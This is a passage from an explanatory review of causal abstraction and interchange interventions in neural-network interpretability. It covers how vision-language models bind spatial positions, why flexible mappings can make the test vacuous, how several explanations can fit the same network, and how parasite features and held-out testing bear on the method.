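Cui, Prakash and colleagues (*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) used interchange interventions to find out how models that answer questions about pictures keep track of where objects are. In these models, a vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, called a token, and a language model reads these tokens together with the question. Each picture in the first three sets showed three coloured squares, shapes or everyday objects in a row or column. The questions asked for an object's colour, shape or name, given its position relative to another object. A fourth set combined photographs of real objects.

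The study covered five models: two sizes of Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4b and Pixtral-12B. For each set, Cui and colleagues used 100 pairs of pictures that a model had answered correctly. This selection matters most for Pixtral, because it was right on only 55% to 63% of the synthetic pictures, while the other models were right on at least 96%.

Their first experiment shows how a swap can distinguish two variables, the position of the correct square and its colour. Suppose the correct square is the first in the base picture, which is red, and the third in the source picture, which is black. The third square in the base picture is blue. They copied the state at the last word of the question from the source run to the base run. If that state encodes a position, the model should answer "blue", and if it encodes the answer itself, the model should answer "black". In Qwen2-VL-7B, swaps in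 layers 0 to 19 of the language model changed nothing, those in layers 20 to 22 produced "blue", and those from layer 23 on produced "black". The model thus first selects a position and then looks up the colour there.

To find where the position information comes from, they exchanged the states of the left and right objects in Qwen2-VL-7B, using the coloured squares. They chose the source picture so that each object kept its colour but received states computed on the opposite side. If these states carry the position, a question about the left square should now return the colour of the right one.

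| States swapped | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Tokens at the objects' own positions | No reliable change at any layer |
| The same tokens and the background strips around them | Switches, from the encoder's output up to layer 24 |
| Tokens at the objects' own positions, after removing order information from the encoder's output | Switches in the middle layers, between 11 and 20 |

An object's position is therefore also stored outside the area where the object appears. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern with the other models and pictures. Probes also recovered the order of the objects from background tokens, in strips lined up with each object. The third row shows that the language model can build its own record of the order at the objects' positions, but this record acts mainly as a backup. Without the encoder's order information, accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above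 the 33.3% expected by chance.

The strips measure location only coarsely. Qwen2-VL-7B divides these pictures into 12 by 12 tokens. A square covers 2 by 2 tokens and each strip is 4 tokens wide, so when the objects are in a row, the two strips cover two thirds of the picture. The comparison also shows that the objects' own tokens are not enough, but it does not show that the background alone would be enough.

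Other studies suggest that where a network stores a factor depends on the factor and the layer. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) swapped the tokens that contained data points between scatter plots. The swap changed the answer every time at the first layer of the vision encoder, where, as they note, it amounts to exchanging the pictures. It changed the answer less often in deeper layers, as the information spread to other tokens. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used probes on diagrams and could decode the colour and shape of a node near that node, but the number of nodes from nearly all background patches. They could also decode the direction of an arrow from the model's states, although the model's answers about it were right only 53.9% of the time,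 with 50% expected by chance. A decodable factor may therefore have little influence on the output.

Given these results, the states at the beak's position in a bird classifier may not contain all of the network's information about the beak. The results do not show where a bird classifier stores that information, because all these models were trained to answer questions in words.

Cui and colleagues also tested their findings on 2,687 ordinary photographs. They could not easily design exact swaps for these, so they strengthened the order information in all image tokens, using the directions their probes had learned. This corrected 54.5% of the smaller Qwen2-VL model's errors and 40.2% of Gemma's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. They chose the strength separately for each photograph, which makes success easier, but the improvement persisted when they chose it on one set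 of photographs and tested it on another. The experiment supports the claim that order information causally affects the models' answers about photographs, though it is less specific than a swap that predicts a particular new answer.

### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a restricted kind of mapping, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it the test becomes empty. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under five conditions:

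- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

If the mapping is a lookup table, the test can succeed even if the network never used the beak. Every photograph produces different activations, so the table can list whether each set of activations comes from a photograph with a beak. After a swap, the table can return whatever activations lead to the output that the proposed model requires.

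Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such mappings in practice. Their main language task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy even on untrained language models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this case, because random networks violate the fifth condition. For a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of a rotation rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start.

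### Several models that pass the same test

Incompatible explanations can pass the test even with simple mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The earlier network follows the same rule when it outputs "spoonbill" for a beak or water but not both. The rule can be computed as "at least one, and not both" or as "beak without water, or water without beak", which are different algorithms with different intermediate variables.

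The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each. They also started from circuits, which are parts of the network that produce the right outputs on their own, and found 85 perfect ones, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In a broader set of experiments, fewer than 2% of the networks had only one minimal mapping, and none had only one circuit with only one interpretation.

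The numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a unit that has no effect. The perfect mappings for both algorithms are harder to dismiss. Larger networks had more explanations, but training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. It is unclear how these two effects balance in a large image classifier. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a fixed pair of models does not, in general, have a single alignment.

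### Restricting the mapping and testing it on new inputs

The usual reply to the lookup-table problem is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained on artificial tasks have done so. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to believe the network stores the features linearly. Otherwise, an investigator has to trade accuracy against the complexity of the mapping, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

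*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linearity is not enough, because a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions, one that detects a factor and another that controls the output. Suppose network B has a unit $h_1$ that is 1 for pictures with water and −1 for the rest, and the network outputs "spoonbill" when $h_1$ is positive. A second unit, $h_2$, is 3 if there is a beak and −3 if not, but nothing later in the network uses it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the coordinate $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. For two pictures without water, the units are $(-1, -3)$ in a base without a beak and $(-1, 3)$ in a source with one. Replacing the base's coordinate with the source's adds 3 to both units of the base and gives $(2, 0)$, so the network outputs "spoonbill". The beak appears to cause the output, although the output of network B does not depend on it. Changing $h_2$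 alone would reveal the mistake, because the output would stay the same.

*Parasite Features* tested language models using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. One mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. Another seemed to find the "carry the one" step in a model that adds two-digit numbers, but removing the two coordinates reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model's addition hardly depends on them, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a removed part. Plain rotations were less successful at producing such false variables, but the paper proves that they can do so under stricter conditions.

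A second check is to test the mapping on new inputs. In the sentence task, the flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, as one would expect of a lookup table. But the false variables in *Parasite Features* passed on held-out examples, so a mapping should also have to predict the effect of removing the supposed variable or of changing several variables at once. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) similarly recommends combining separate groups of low-level variables, a penalty for ignoring real causal influences, and interventions on several variables together. These measures reduce the problem of contrived mappings but do not eliminate it.

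Another reply is to accept more than one explanation. Scientists often describe the same system at several levels, and Méloux and colleagues agree that such descriptions need not conflict. The explanations in their own examples do conflict, because they fixed both the level and the behaviour to be explained, but they suggest that predicting and controlling the network may be enough for some purposes. For example, two models of a bird classifier might disagree about its intermediate steps but agree that replacing the beak changes the output. That shared prediction is enough for someone asking only about the beak, but not for someone who wants to repair one of the steps.

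### Supplying the factors and the pictures

Someone has to propose the factors, because causal abstraction does not discover them. They must also suggest how the factors combine and know their values in each picture to compute what the proposed model predicts. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. A low score is hard to interpret, because the proposed model may be wrong or the search may have missed the right mapping, as in the example with the square and the circle.

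The pictures must also include some in which the proposed factor differs from other factors the unit might represent. Beak and water agree in 900 of the 1,000 bird pictures, so an investigator who wrongly matches network B's water unit to the variable "beak" still gets an accuracy of 0.9 on random pairs. Without the 100 exceptions, the accuracy would be 1 and the test would not reveal the mistake.

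Cui and colleagues avoided this by generating pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one factor. They needed such pairs because swapping a whole token transfers everything recorded in it. A learned rotation can select one factor even when the pictures differ in many, provided the factors occur in enough different combinations.
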